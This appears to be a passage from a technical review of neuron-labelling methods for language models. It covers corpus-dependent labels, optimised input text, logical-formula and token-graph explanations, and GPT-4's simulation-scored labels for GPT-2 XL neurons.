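Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. It is safer to sort each corpus separately and test the label from one on the others than to pool the corpora before sorting, as *NeuronScope* (2026) does with chat logs and web text. For a given neuron and pair of the four BERT corpora, the activation ranges of the two top-ten lists overlapped in only 38 per cent of cases. In the other 62 per cent, a pooled top ten would come entirely from one corpus, and the reader would never see the conflicting list from the other.

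*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the illusion may not affect certain neurons in GPT-2 Large. The study took its prompts from the Pile, a large collection of many kinds of text. Each of its 50 sets of top prompts drew on at least two parts of the collection, and 46 drew on three or more. This makes it somewhat less likely that a label fits only one source. But the study deliberately selected neurons that promote one particular next word, and such neurons are more likely to behave consistently. It also acknowledges that a neuron's top prompts might all be ordinary prose and so not show what the neuron does in other kinds of text.

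*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) gives more direct evidence that labels can transfer. It labels autoencoder features of three networks that compute text embeddings for medical search. In each network, labels written from a single medical corpus partly predicted the features' activations on five other datasets. At least for learned features, then, dependence on the corpus is a matter of degree.

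Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested how stable the label scores are. They labelled features of two language models on the Pile, the web collection C4, Wikipedia and computer code. One measure was the correlation between a feature's real activations and those a language model predicted from its label. By this measure, the ten best features on the Pile and the ten best on C4 overlapped less than expected by chance, although both corpora contain general web text.

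Much of this difference is probably noise, though it seems similar to the BERT result. Two random samples from the same corpus also produced top-ten lists with roughly chance-level overlap. Researchers therefore need to check how much a label's score varies within the original corpus before concluding that the label fails in a new one.

### Writing text for the neuron

Another response is to construct top contexts instead of searching a corpus for them. Poerner and colleagues argued in 2018 that a corpus can mislead in two ways. It contains few ungrammatical sentences, so a neuron that ignores grammar may appear sensitive to it. If a neuron responds to both food and sport, its top contexts may show only one, because the two rarely occur together.

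With images, one can start from noise and gradually change the pixels to raise a neuron's activation. This doesn't work directly with words, because there is no word halfway between "horse" and "motorcycle". Word embeddings can change gradually, but when Poerner and colleagues adjusted them freely, the resulting embeddings were not close to any real word's, and replacing them with the nearest words lost the advantage over corpus search.

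They therefore adjusted probabilities over the vocabulary instead, and gave the network the corresponding blend of word embeddings. For position *t*, with adjustable scores **x**ₜ, the probabilities are

**p**ₜ = softmax[(log softmax(**x**ₜ) + **g**ₜ) / τ]

Softmax turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The term **g**ₜ is Gumbel noise, a kind of random noise chosen so that picking the word with the highest result is equivalent to drawing a word at random with the probabilities softmax(**x**ₜ). The temperature τ controls how much the words are blended. If two words differ by 1 in the sum inside the brackets, a temperature of 1 gives them weights of 73 and 27 per cent, while a temperature of 0.1 gives the higher-scoring word more than 99.99 per cent. The search starts with blends, which gradient methods can improve, and then slowly lowers τ.

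The method beat corpus search in both pathways of Imaginet when it used the noise and the falling temperature. Without them, the best input could remain a blend that never appeared in the network's training, and the method did worse than corpus search.

For the neuron that predicts "race", the constructed input was closer to racing in general than the corpus window about horses was. But the constructed input contained words for both horses and motorcycles, so one would have to test them separately to show that the neuron responds to motorcycles alone.

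Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, tried the same technique on BERT. Although they started from one of the ten best corpus sentences, they often failed to match its activation. In one case, "hands" was the best word for a position, but the search had given it a very low weight early on and ended up choosing among the word pieces "pile", "gas" and "gles". They also found a neuron that was highly active on "for" but not on words with similar embeddings, so a gradual search would have nothing to guide it towards "for".

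Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, object to forcing the input to become words. They optimized a single unrestricted input for each of 924 BERT neurons and reached a mean activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the best real word. They conclude that words capture only about 3 per cent of a neuron's potential and may not explain it faithfully. But BERT never receives these optimized inputs in normal use, so a neuron's response to them is weak evidence of what it does with text. A single word is also a poor substitute for a sentence.

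*Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) avoided blends by replacing one real token at a time, using gradients to suggest replacements and favouring text to which the model assigned high probability. For one feed-forward neuron in Pythia-12B, the generated prompts contained "for example", the Spanish "ejemplo", misspellings such as "Exsample" and odd combinations like "ie example, if". At comparable fluency, these prompts activated the neuron more strongly than the best passages from 500 million tokens of the Pile. "Example" seems a good label for activations above 5, but many unrelated prompts produced activations up to that level. Thompson and colleagues therefore warn that the strongest prompts may not represent a neuron's usual behaviour.

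They also generated prompts that strongly activated random directions. Generated text can reduce the dependence on a corpus, but finding text that strongly activates a direction doesn't show that the direction has any meaning in the model.

In November 2026, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues replaced the separate search for each direction with a trained generator (*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*). They fine-tuned a copy of the language model Qwen3.6-27B to write text for any given direction in the original model's activations, and rewarded it when the text produced activations close to that direction. They tested it on directions with known meanings, which they built for 334 concepts by subtracting the mean activation on unrelated texts from the mean on texts about the concept. A language model was then given eight texts per direction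 and had to pick the right concept out of ten. It picked correctly for 96 per cent of the directions with generated texts and 61 per cent with the best passages from a corpus of 10 million tokens.

For autoencoder features, whose meaning nobody knew in advance, corpus text gave better labels. Labels written from corpus passages fitted 71 per cent of the held-out passages that activated a feature, while labels written from generated text fitted only 38 per cent, though the latter produced fewer false matches. De Schamphelaere and colleagues attribute the gap to the generator's lack of variety, since its reward favours the single best text and it therefore tends to write similar examples. The held-out passages also came from a corpus, which may have favoured the labels written from corpus text.

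## Labels that can be run as predictors: logical formulas and token graphs

Someone has to decide whether a new sentence fits a label like "TV shows". A label can also be a rule that a computer applies by itself to predict whether the neuron will be active on any text. A program then counts how often the prediction is wrong. Mu and Andreas (2020) wrote such rules as logical formulas in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, and Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) built them as graphs of tokens in *Neuron to Graph*.

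### Turning activations into masks

Mu and Andreas studied a network for natural language inference. Given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, it predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). For example, "A man runs" entails "A man is moving" and contradicts "A man is sleeping". A recurrent encoder turns each sentence into 512 numbers, and two layers of 1,024 neurons compute the answer from these. Mu and Andreas labelled neurons in the upper layer, where each neuron has one activation per sentence pair.

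They ran 10,000 pairs through the network. For each neuron, they wrote a 1 for every pair on which its activation was above zero and a 0 for the rest. This list is the neuron's mask. They left out neurons that were active on fewer than 500 pairs.

Each concept has a mask too, with a 1 for every pair that contains it. The concepts are the 2,000 most common words and a set of part-of-speech tags. Each is counted separately for the premise and the hypothesis, so "hyp:sleeping" means that the hypothesis contains "sleeping". Four more concepts record whether the two sentences share more than 0, 25, 50 or 75 per cent of their words. That makes a little over 4,000 concepts.

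The score of a label is its intersection over union (IoU) with the neuron: the number of pairs that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of the two. Take a neuron with these invented activations:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Activation | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man runs. | A man is sleeping. | 8.2 | 1 |
| Children play football. | Children are sleeping. | 6.5 | 1 |
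| A girl jumps. | A girl is sitting. | 5.9 | 1 |
| A dog swims. | A dog is sitting. | 3.1 | 1 |
| A man sings. | Nobody is singing. | 0.4 | 1 |
| A boy is sitting outside. | A boy is sitting. | 0 | 0 |
| A woman is sitting. | A woman is resting. | 0 | 0 |
| A girl reads. | A girl has a book. | 0 | 0 |

The label "hyp:sleeping" fits two pairs, and the neuron is active on both. Five pairs fit the label or activate the neuron, so the IoU is 2/5, or 0.40. "hyp:sleeping OR hyp:sitting" scores 4/6, or 0.67. Adding "AND NOT pre:sitting" excludes the pair about the boy outside and raises the score to 4/5, or 0.80.

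IoU depends on precision and recall as follows:

1/IoU = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1

IoU therefore can't be higher than either of the two. It was also one of five measures, out of 18, that passed both tests by Oikarinen and colleagues.

### Searching for a formula

The number of possible formulas grows very quickly as formulas get longer. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) give a rule for counting them in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*. With 4,000 concepts and three ways of attaching a new one (AND, OR, AND NOT), the rule yields about 48 million formulas with two concepts and 8 × 10¹⁹ with five.

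Mu and Andreas used beam search, which tries only a tiny part of the possible formulas. The program scores each concept on its own and keeps the best ten. It then combines each of the ten with every concept, keeps the best ten results, and repeats this until the formulas reach a maximum length. Reaching a length of five concepts requires scoring roughly half a million formulas. Mu and Andreas also added a NEIGHBORS operator, which is true if a sentence contains any of the five words closest in meaning to a given word.

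Beam search can discard a concept that scores badly alone but would be useful in combination with others. La Rosa and Gilpin developed a search that is guaranteed to find the best formula, and tested it on image networks. Where concepts overlapped, 10 to 40 per cent of the formulas from beam search were not the best. They did not test text, but the problem could easily be as bad there, because every sentence contains many words and tags.

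The average IoU rose with the maximum length of the formula and was still rising past 30 concepts. Some of this rise is unavoidable, because a higher maximum gives the search more formulas to choose from and it keeps the best one. In the example above, adding "OR hyp:nobody" would bring the score to 1, and so would adding "OR pre:sings", because "sings" occurs only in that pair. Mu and Andreas chose and scored their formulas on the same 10,000 pairs, so it is unclear how much of the rise comes from coincidences like this. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend scoring a label on separate data for this reason.

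Longer formulas also differ more from neuron to neuron. When each label was a single concept, 39 per cent of the labels belonged to only one neuron, and 17 neurons shared the label "noun in the premise". With up to five concepts per label, 96 per cent were unique. Mu and Andreas take this as a sign of specialization, but so many formulas are available that two neurons with slightly different masks will usually get different ones even if they detect much the same thing.

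### Shortcuts in the inference network

The formulas revealed that many neurons follow crude rules about words. These are five of them, with at most five concepts each:

| Unit | Formula, in words | IoU | Answer it favours most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | "nobody" in the hypothesis; no "hair", adverb or "'s" in the premise | 0.465 | contradiction |
| 15 | "eating", "sitting", "sleeping" or "sits" in the hypothesis; no "sits" in the premise | 0.239 | contradiction |
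| 870 | "man" in the premise but not the hypothesis, or "eating" in the hypothesis, and no "woman" in the premise; or "dancing" in the hypothesis | 0.123 | contradiction |
| 99 | over 75 per cent shared words, no adjective in the hypothesis and no "people" in the premise; or "basket" or "tv" in the premise | 0.118 | entailment |
| 473 | a noun in the premise; no "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody" in the hypothesis | 0.586 | entailment |

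Earlier research found that "sleeping" and "nobody" are the two words most strongly associated with contradiction in this dataset. A network can therefore often predict "contradiction" from the hypothesis alone, and units 15 and 39 seem to contribute to these predictions.

Mu and Andreas used the formulas to write sentences that the network would misclassify. For the premise "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen", they changed the hypothesis from "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". The right answer changes from entailment to neutral, but the network's answer changed to contradiction. This prediction came from a label, and a list of top contexts would rarely suggest one so specific. But Mu and Andreas print only a few such edits and give no success rate.

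*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, argues that the method doesn't make clear how a neuron affects the output. This criticism is a little harsh, because these neurons feed directly into the three answers and Mu and Andreas report the connection weights. But adding "nobody" changes the input to the whole network. Setting unit 39 to zero and repeating the test would show how much of the mistake is due to that neuron.

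Some of the formulas fit worse than their summaries suggest. Mu and Andreas describe unit 870 as gender-sensitive and show two pairs that activate it. The pair with the higher activation has the premise "A guy pointing at a giant blackberry" and a woman in its hypothesis. The formula requires the word "man", so it is false for this pair. A human reader would have written "a man in the premise, a woman in the hypothesis", which covers both pairs.

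Unit 473 has the highest score in the table, but Mu and Andreas call its role unclear. Its formula must be true of most pairs, since nearly every premise contains a noun. A label that fits every pair has an IoU equal to the share of pairs on which the neuron is active. If a neuron is active on 60 per cent of pairs, such a label scores 0.60 even though it gives no information about what the neuron responds to. An IoU of 0.465 for "nobody" is far more impressive because that concept is much rarer.

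Mu and Andreas also measured the network's accuracy on the sentence pairs that activated each neuron. With formulas of up to three concepts, accuracy was lower for neurons with higher IoU (r = −0.60). Their explanation is that a few words are not enough to determine whether one sentence follows from another, so a neuron that fits a simple rule probably relies on a spurious one. This is plausible, but IoU depends partly on how often a neuron is active, so a comparison of equally active neurons would be more convincing.

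The masks also ignore the strength of an activation, so 0.4 counts as much as 30. Explanations of neurons in image networks lose similar information because they usually consider only the highest activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) addresses this by dividing the activations into several ranges and finding a formula for each.

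### From top passages to a graph

Foote and colleagues wanted to predict a neuron's activation on every token. They studied a six-layer transformer with 3,072 feed-forward neurons per layer. Its activation function, SoLU, tends to limit how many neurons are active at once, which should make polysemantic neurons rarer. For each neuron, they took the 20 highest-activating passages from a public database, built the neuron's token graph from ten of them and kept the other ten for testing.

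A neuron might respond to "except" after words like "everyone". The activations in this example are invented, but Foote and colleagues print a similar token graph.

1. Find the token with the highest activation in a passage and remove everything else. Then restore the preceding tokens one by one until the activation is at least half its original value. If "except" has an activation of 4.0 in the full passage, 0.6 alone and 3.2 in "everyone except", the program stops at "everyone except".
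2. Replace each remaining token with a padding token and compute its importance, 1 − *a*(masked)/*a*(original). If the activation falls from 3.2 to 0.6 without "everyone", the importance of "everyone" is 0.81.
3. Use DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, to suggest substitutes for the important tokens. Keep a substitute if the activation stays at or above half. "Nobody except", at 2.4, would pass, and "room except", at 0.7, would not.
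4. Store each surviving text as a path that starts at the active token and runs backwards. Unimportant tokens become wildcards, each of which matches any single token. The end of the path records the activation as a share of the neuron's maximum.

To make a prediction, the program compares each token of a new text, and the tokens before it, with the stored paths. If the neuron's maximum is 4.0, "nobody except" gives a prediction of 0.6. A token that matches no path gets 0.

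Foote and colleagues draw a simpler version of the graph that makes the predictions, leaving out the wildcards and merging identical tokens at the same depth. A reader of the drawing cannot tell, for instance, that "everyone" must stand exactly two tokens before "except", or that two context words never occurred together. The published scores therefore apply to the full graph, not the drawing.

### Accuracy by layer

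A neuron counted as strongly active on a token if its activation was above half its maximum. Foote and colleagues compared their graphs with two lookup tables. One stores the highest activation of each token regardless of context, and the other stores each token together with the five before it. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), averaged over neurons.

| Layer | Graph precision | Graph recall | Graph F1 | Single-token F1 | Token-with-context F1 |
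|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The graphs score higher than both tables in every layer, but their F1 nearly halves between the first layer and the last. Foote and colleagues explain that later neurons respond to more abstract concepts, which can take many forms, so ten passages don't cover them. This accounts well for the fall in recall, but precision fell much further, which means the graphs increasingly predict activity where there is none. An earlier version of the study, *N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), suggests that the graphs over-generalize and miss details of the context. Step 1 probably contributes, because it removes any context that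 isn't needed to reach half the activation.

The scores would probably be lower on ordinary text. All the test passages come from the neuron's top 20, so each contains at least one very strong activation. Suppose a graph makes ten correct predictions and five false ones in ten such passages, for a precision of 0.67. If ten ordinary passages contain only one strong activation and the graph still makes five false predictions, its precision is at most 0.17.

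The test passages may also resemble the training passages too closely. In layer 5, the table of tokens with context had a recall of 0.26, so about a quarter of the strong activations followed the same five tokens as in the other half of the passages. Foote and colleagues attribute the higher recall to neurons in later layers needing longer and more specific contexts, but stock phrases could also explain it. One graph in the earlier version, for a layer-3 neuron, is about software licences, which contain a lot of identical wording.

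### What each vocabulary can express

Na and colleagues took their labels from the phrases in a neuron's top ten sentences. Their vocabulary differs from those of formulas and graphs in several ways:

| | Parse-tree phrases | Formulas | Token graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the words | top ten sentences | fixed list of common words | top ten passages and substitutes |
| Word order | within a phrase | no | yes |
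| Grammatical categories | no | yes, from tags | no |
| Alternatives | three separate labels | OR | branches |
| Absence of a word | no | NOT | no |

A token graph can distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", but a logical formula cannot, because its masks record only which words are present. However, a graph needs a separate branch for every noun in a pattern that a formula would capture with one tag. Formulas can also express relations between two sentences, such as shared words, if those relations are on the list of concepts used to build formulas. A formula cannot include a rare word that is missing from the list, even if the neuron responds strongly to it.

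None of the three can represent a topic such as "TV shows" directly; at best they can list words that suggest it. Repetition is just as hard to represent. Foote and colleagues searched the graphs for tokens that appear both as context and as the active token, and found a neuron that seems to respond to any repeated sequence. Its graph is a collection of unrelated tokens, and a person had to recognize that repetition was what they had in common.

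NOT is useful because it lets a formula include exceptions. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature in GPT-2 that is active at the end of web addresses, but much less so if "twitter" appears in the text. A label based on top contexts or a token graph would be "web addresses", which misses the exception.

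Graphs have an advantage for polysemantic neurons, because unrelated patterns form separate pieces of the graph. One neuron's graph has three pieces, for a Dutch, an English and a Swedish phrase. Graphs are also easy to compare. Foote and colleagues found 60 pairs of similar neurons whose graphs shared over 90 per cent of their tokens. In one pair, a neuron in layer 1 and a neuron in layer 4 had identical graphs.

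The methods use computing time differently. For formulas, the network processes the corpus only once, and the search compares stored masks. Annotation takes the most effort, though a program can supply the tags. Sajjad and colleagues therefore list the method as needing labelled data but no human reader. Parse-tree phrases and graphs need no list of concepts, but the network has to process every candidate phrase or altered passage. Foote and colleagues processed all 18,432 neurons in about 48 hours on one modest graphics processor, or around nine seconds per neuron, whereas a person would need minutes for each.

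### Readable labels and accurate ones

A formula with five concepts is readable, although "or 'basket' or 'tv'" already makes unit 99 harder to understand. A formula with 30 concepts scores higher but no longer gives the reader a clear idea of the neuron. Friedman and colleagues had the same problem with rules of the form "'if', then later 'then'". Most features in their study needed around 100 such rules for a good description. Features in later layers tended to need more rules, and the rules still fitted them less well.

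Broader building blocks can make a label shorter without losing accuracy. In *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes each label as a pattern whose parts can be exact strings, all forms of a word, or whole categories such as "colour". The patterns predicted the activity of autoencoder features about as well as ordinary English labels did. Their median length was 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two kinds of English label. However, a language model must decide what counts as a colour, so these patterns can't be run mechanically, unlike formulas and graphs.

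Boggust and colleagues also tested whether people could use the labels. They asked 24 AI experts to read a label, then write three phrases that should activate the feature and one similar phrase that should not. They then measured the difference in activation. For nine of 12 features, people did at least as well with the patterns as with English. An English label for "expected to" misled one participant because it added that the phrase indicates anticipation. Short labels could also mislead. Given only "days of the week", many participants wrote a single word such as "Monday", which barely activated a feature that responds to days within full sentences. Neither Mu and Andreas nor Foote and colleagues ran such a test, so it is unknown how well people can predict a neuron's activation from a long formula or a large graph.

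Some uses of a label don't require anyone to read it. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), a study from OpenAI, uses an improved version of Neuron to Graph because measuring the precision of English labels with GPT-4 was too expensive. The results varied widely between features. The graph for a feature active on words like "pranks" had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while the graph for a feature active inside strings of digits had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05.

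The OpenAI researchers then replaced the features' real activations in GPT-2 with the graphs' predictions and ran the rest of the model. Mu and Andreas had left open whether formulas could replace neurons in this way. With these predictions, GPT-2 predicted the next token better than a model based only on which tokens tend to follow each other, though the researchers acknowledge that the graphs capture only very simple patterns.

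## GPT-4 writes labels for the neurons of GPT-2 XL

The graduate students who worked for Geva and colleagues could name a topic such as "TV shows", which formulas and token graphs cannot do. But the students took 8.5 minutes per list. At that pace, it would take more than 40,000 hours to label the 307,200 feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI gave the students' task to GPT-4 and published a label and a score for every one of these neurons.

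### Predicting activations from a label

As Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, it has three steps:

1. Run 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens from the training data through GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, take the five excerpts with the highest activation on any single token. Show them to GPT-4 as a list of tokens, each followed by its activation, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
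2. Give GPT-4 the label and some new excerpts, without the activations, and have it predict the neuron's activation on every token.
3. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. This is the simulation score.

GPT-4 is the "explainer" in the first step and the "simulator" in the second. The simulator rates each token from 0 to 10. Its prediction for a token is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability GPT-4 assigns to each.

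Showing GPT-4 more than five excerpts did not noticeably improve the scores, and including text with lower activations made them worse, according to Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024), who reused the data in *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*.

The second step is the main advance over the students' work. The students never had to say where a neuron would be inactive, but the simulator has to predict the neuron's activity on every token, and its score drops when it predicts activity where there is none.

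### A worked example

Suppose a neuron responds to hot drinks, and GPT-4 is given two excerpts, "She poured the tea" and "He ordered a beer". The numbers in this example are invented.

| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "hot drinks" | Predicted from "drinks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| poured | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| tea | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| He | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ordered | 0 | 1 | 1 |
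| a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| beer | 0 | 1 | 9 |

With real activations *a*ᵢ, predictions *s*ᵢ and means *ā* and *s̄*, the score is

r = Σᵢ (*a*ᵢ − *ā*)(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*) / √[ Σᵢ (*a*ᵢ − *ā*)² · Σᵢ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)² ]

The sums run over all the tokens of all the excerpts together. The label "hot drinks" scores 74 / √(86 × 66), or 0.98. The label "drinks" scores 62 / √(86 × 114), or 0.63, because of the wrong prediction for "beer". If the second excerpt had been "He left at noon", both labels would have scored above 0.99, which is why the research group EleutherAI describes the score as biased towards recall.

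Correlation measures how well the simulator's predictions match the pattern of high and low activations. It ignores scale, so halving every prediction would not change the score.

### Choosing the text for scoring

Many neurons are active too rarely to be tested on random text. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a unit that is active on 0.01 per cent of tokens. If its active tokens are scattered independently, ten random excerpts of 64 tokens each will contain none of them about 94 per cent of the time. The real activations are then all zero and the correlation is undefined.

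Bills and colleagues therefore also scored labels on a mix of five top excerpts and five random ones. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) gives a second reason for the mix. A polysemantic neuron may have no short description of everything it does, but the mix can still be used to check whether the method works on the behaviour shown in its top excerpts.

The excerpts used to score a label come from the same corpus as those used to write it, so a high score doesn't rule out the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT. OpenAI warns in its summary that even labels with high scores could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

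Bills and colleagues also tried a more demanding test, called ablation scoring. They replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones, let GPT-2 XL continue its computation, and measured how much its predictions of the next token changed. The score is

1 − E[JSD(simulated, real)] / E[JSD(mean, real)]

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. "Real" is the model's normal output. "Simulated" is its output when the predicted activation replaces the neuron's actual one, and "mean" is its output when the neuron's average activation does. E averages over the text. If using the average changes the output by 0.008 and using the prediction changes it by 0.002, the score is 0.75.

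*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) explains that the predictions have to be rescaled first, because their size matters here. Ablation scoring took too much computation for routine use. Bills and colleagues found correlation a reasonable substitute and mostly used it instead.

### Low scores for most neurons

Pichat and colleagues report a mean score of only about 0.15. At that correlation, the predictions account for about 2 per cent of the variance in a neuron's activations. Scores also tended to be lower in deeper layers, as they did for Foote and colleagues' token graphs.

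*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) compares the published scores with those of a rule that ignores the label. For 400 neurons from the OpenAI release, Chen predicted an activation of 1 for every token in the top five excerpts and 0 for every token in the others. This rule had an average score of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4, and scored higher on 287 of the 400 neurons.

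The comparison is unfair to GPT-4, which had no information about which excerpts were at the top. But it shows that a simulator can score fairly well by distinguishing top excerpts from random ones, even if it predicts poorly which tokens in the top excerpts activate the neuron.

The labels do contain information about the neurons. Chen had a commercial model called Jev predict activations from GPT-4's labels for the same neurons. Its average score was 0.197 with the correct labels and 0.017 with the labels shuffled among the neurons. With a small open model as the simulator instead of Jev, the correct labels averaged 0.125. A label's score therefore depends partly on the simulator, and some good labels may have low scores because GPT-4 predicted activations from them poorly.

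### The thousand best labels

Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had labels that scored at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues later counted about 1,700 such neurons in the released data. Lee and colleagues found that the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores were mostly in the early layers.

OpenAI says that, according to GPT-4, these labels account for most of the neurons' *top-activating* behaviour, which leaves out the many weaker activations. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) reports more broadly that the labels account for most of the neurons' behaviour. OpenAI also says that most of these neurons are not very interesting.

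The neurons that the team found interesting tend to depend on context. One responds to "had" when the text describes how things could have been different. Another responds to "together" only after "get". A third responds when a sequence breaks its pattern, as in "1, 2, 3, 5". Some appear to predict the next word, and respond to varied text that is likely to continue with "from". The character-level neurons of Kementchedjhieva and Lopez similarly peaked before the suffix "-ion".

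To find neurons like these, the team compared the labels with a table of each token's average activation. The table predicts the activations of a neuron for the word "together" very well, but it gives the word the same value in "get together" and "together with". If a label predicts a neuron's activations much better than the table does, the neuron probably depends on context.

### Human contractors as a baseline

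Bills and colleagues also had human contractors write labels. GPT-4's labels were worse than theirs, but both had low scores. This may be because many of the neurons have no short description that predicts their activations well, or because the simulator failed to apply good descriptions, and we can't tell which from the scores.

The simulator's predictions improved with model size but remained less accurate than people's, so a contractor's label might have scored higher if another person had used it to predict the activations.

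GPT-4 might also have written labels that GPT-4 could use but people could not, for example by using words with meanings that people would not recognize. The team therefore had the labels compared by people, who preferred those with higher scores. This is evidence against that possibility, but it doesn't show that a person could predict a neuron's activations from its label.

GPT-4's labels were often broader than the excerpts warranted, such as "drinks" when every example was a hot drink.

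### Better labels, larger models

One remedy was to have GPT-4 revise its labels, which improved the scores. GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples to a label, the team measured the neuron's activations on them, and GPT-4 rewrote the label using the results. For the label "drinks", it might propose sentences about milk and beer. If the neuron was inactive on both, GPT-4 might change the label to "hot drinks".

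More capable explainers wrote better labels, but the improvement was slow. Scores changed much more sharply with the size of the model being explained, falling as it grew. OpenAI suggests this may be because later layers are harder to explain. GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters, about a thousandth of what Atkinson and Feucht give as a common estimate for GPT-4. The method therefore worked best on models far smaller than the explainer, and in 2023 it was unclear whether explainers would improve fast enough to keep up with larger models.

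Training models with a different activation function that made activations sparser also raised their neurons' scores. Foote and colleagues chose a model with the SoLU function for a similar reason.

The team also looked for directions that were easier to label than single neurons. They started with a random direction in the activations of one layer. GPT-4 labelled the direction and simulated its activations, and the team then adjusted the direction to increase its correlation with the simulated values. They repeated both steps. In layer 10, the average score rose from 0.147 for neurons to 0.718 for the adjusted directions, which is higher than the scores of about 98.5 per cent of the neurons.

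This result suggests that GPT-4's limitations don't fully explain the low scores, because the same explainer and simulator did well once the direction could change. But the procedure optimizes the same score that is used to judge it. It shows that the layer contains directions that match short English descriptions, but it doesn't show that the model uses those directions.

### Simpler prompts

Lee and colleagues suspected that the original prompt was unnecessarily hard to read. It put a number after every token, which made the text about four times as long, and most of the numbers were zeros. They tried four alternatives. The simplest, called "Summary", shows each excerpt as ordinary text, followed by a list of its most active tokens. It reduced the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959.

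The researchers tested the prompts with GPT-4 and with the cheaper GPT-3.5 as the explainer. Their access to GPT-4 did not include the token probabilities needed for simulation, so they used a version of GPT-3.5 as the simulator throughout.

| | GPT-3.5, original prompt | GPT-3.5, Summary | GPT-4, original prompt | GPT-4, Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation score, random neurons | 0.096 | 0.125 | 0.121 | 0.124 |
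| Simulation score, neurons with an OpenAI score above 0.35 | 0.242 | 0.293 | 0.228 | 0.225 |
| Human rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.49 | 4.31 | 4.37 | 4.40 |

With the shorter prompt, GPT-3.5 wrote labels about as good as GPT-4's. The choice of prompt made no statistically significant difference to the quality of GPT-4's labels. The shorter prompt's clearer format seems to have helped GPT-3.5, the weaker model, find the pattern, while GPT-4 could already find it in the more cluttered prompt.

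For the human ratings, five members of the team compared the labels from all five prompts without knowing which prompt had produced which label. They judged the labels against the neuron's activations in OpenAI's online viewer. Each person rated one neuron per layer, giving 240 ratings per prompt. All the neurons had an OpenAI score above 0.35, so the ratings don't show how good the labels of typical neurons are.

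People rated GPT-4's labels about 4.4 out of 5, but on neurons selected in the same way, the labels had a mean simulation score of less than 0.23. A person who can see the activating text only has to agree that the label fits it, while a simulator has to predict from the label alone which tokens will activate the neuron, and how strongly. Differences in the simulators may also have lowered the scores, but a label can clearly look right to a reader and still be of little use for predicting the neuron's activations.

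Individual labels could still depend heavily on the prompt's format. In one example from *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, GPT-4 labelled a neuron in layer 42 five times from the same text, once with each prompt. The original prompt led to "phrases implying successful achievement or performance", which people rated 4.6. The Summary prompt led to a label about conversational phrases and idioms, rated 2.6, and another prompt led to "verbs followed by adverbs or prepositions", rated 3.6. This variation isn't visible in the averages or to someone who reads only one label.

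### All and only the fitting text

Huang and colleagues tested the labels in which GPT-4 was most confident, using a random sample of 300 from the roughly 1,700 neurons with a score of at least 0.8. In their view, a correct label fits all the text that activates the neuron and no other text. To test this, they treated a label as the set of all strings that fit it. In their example, the set for years between 2000 and 2003 includes expressions like "the year before 2002". No test can cover every such expression, so they used samples.

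For each label, they built two sets of sentences:

- **To test precision,** GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and wrote a sentence around each one. The neuron should be active on all of them.
- **To test recall,** the team searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether this text fitted the label. All of it should.

The team checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95 per cent of them valid. Most of the mistakes involved spelling, which GPT-3.5 judges poorly because it receives tokens instead of letters. When a label was about spelling, a simple program checked the sentences. The team removed incorrect and ambiguous sentences from the test.

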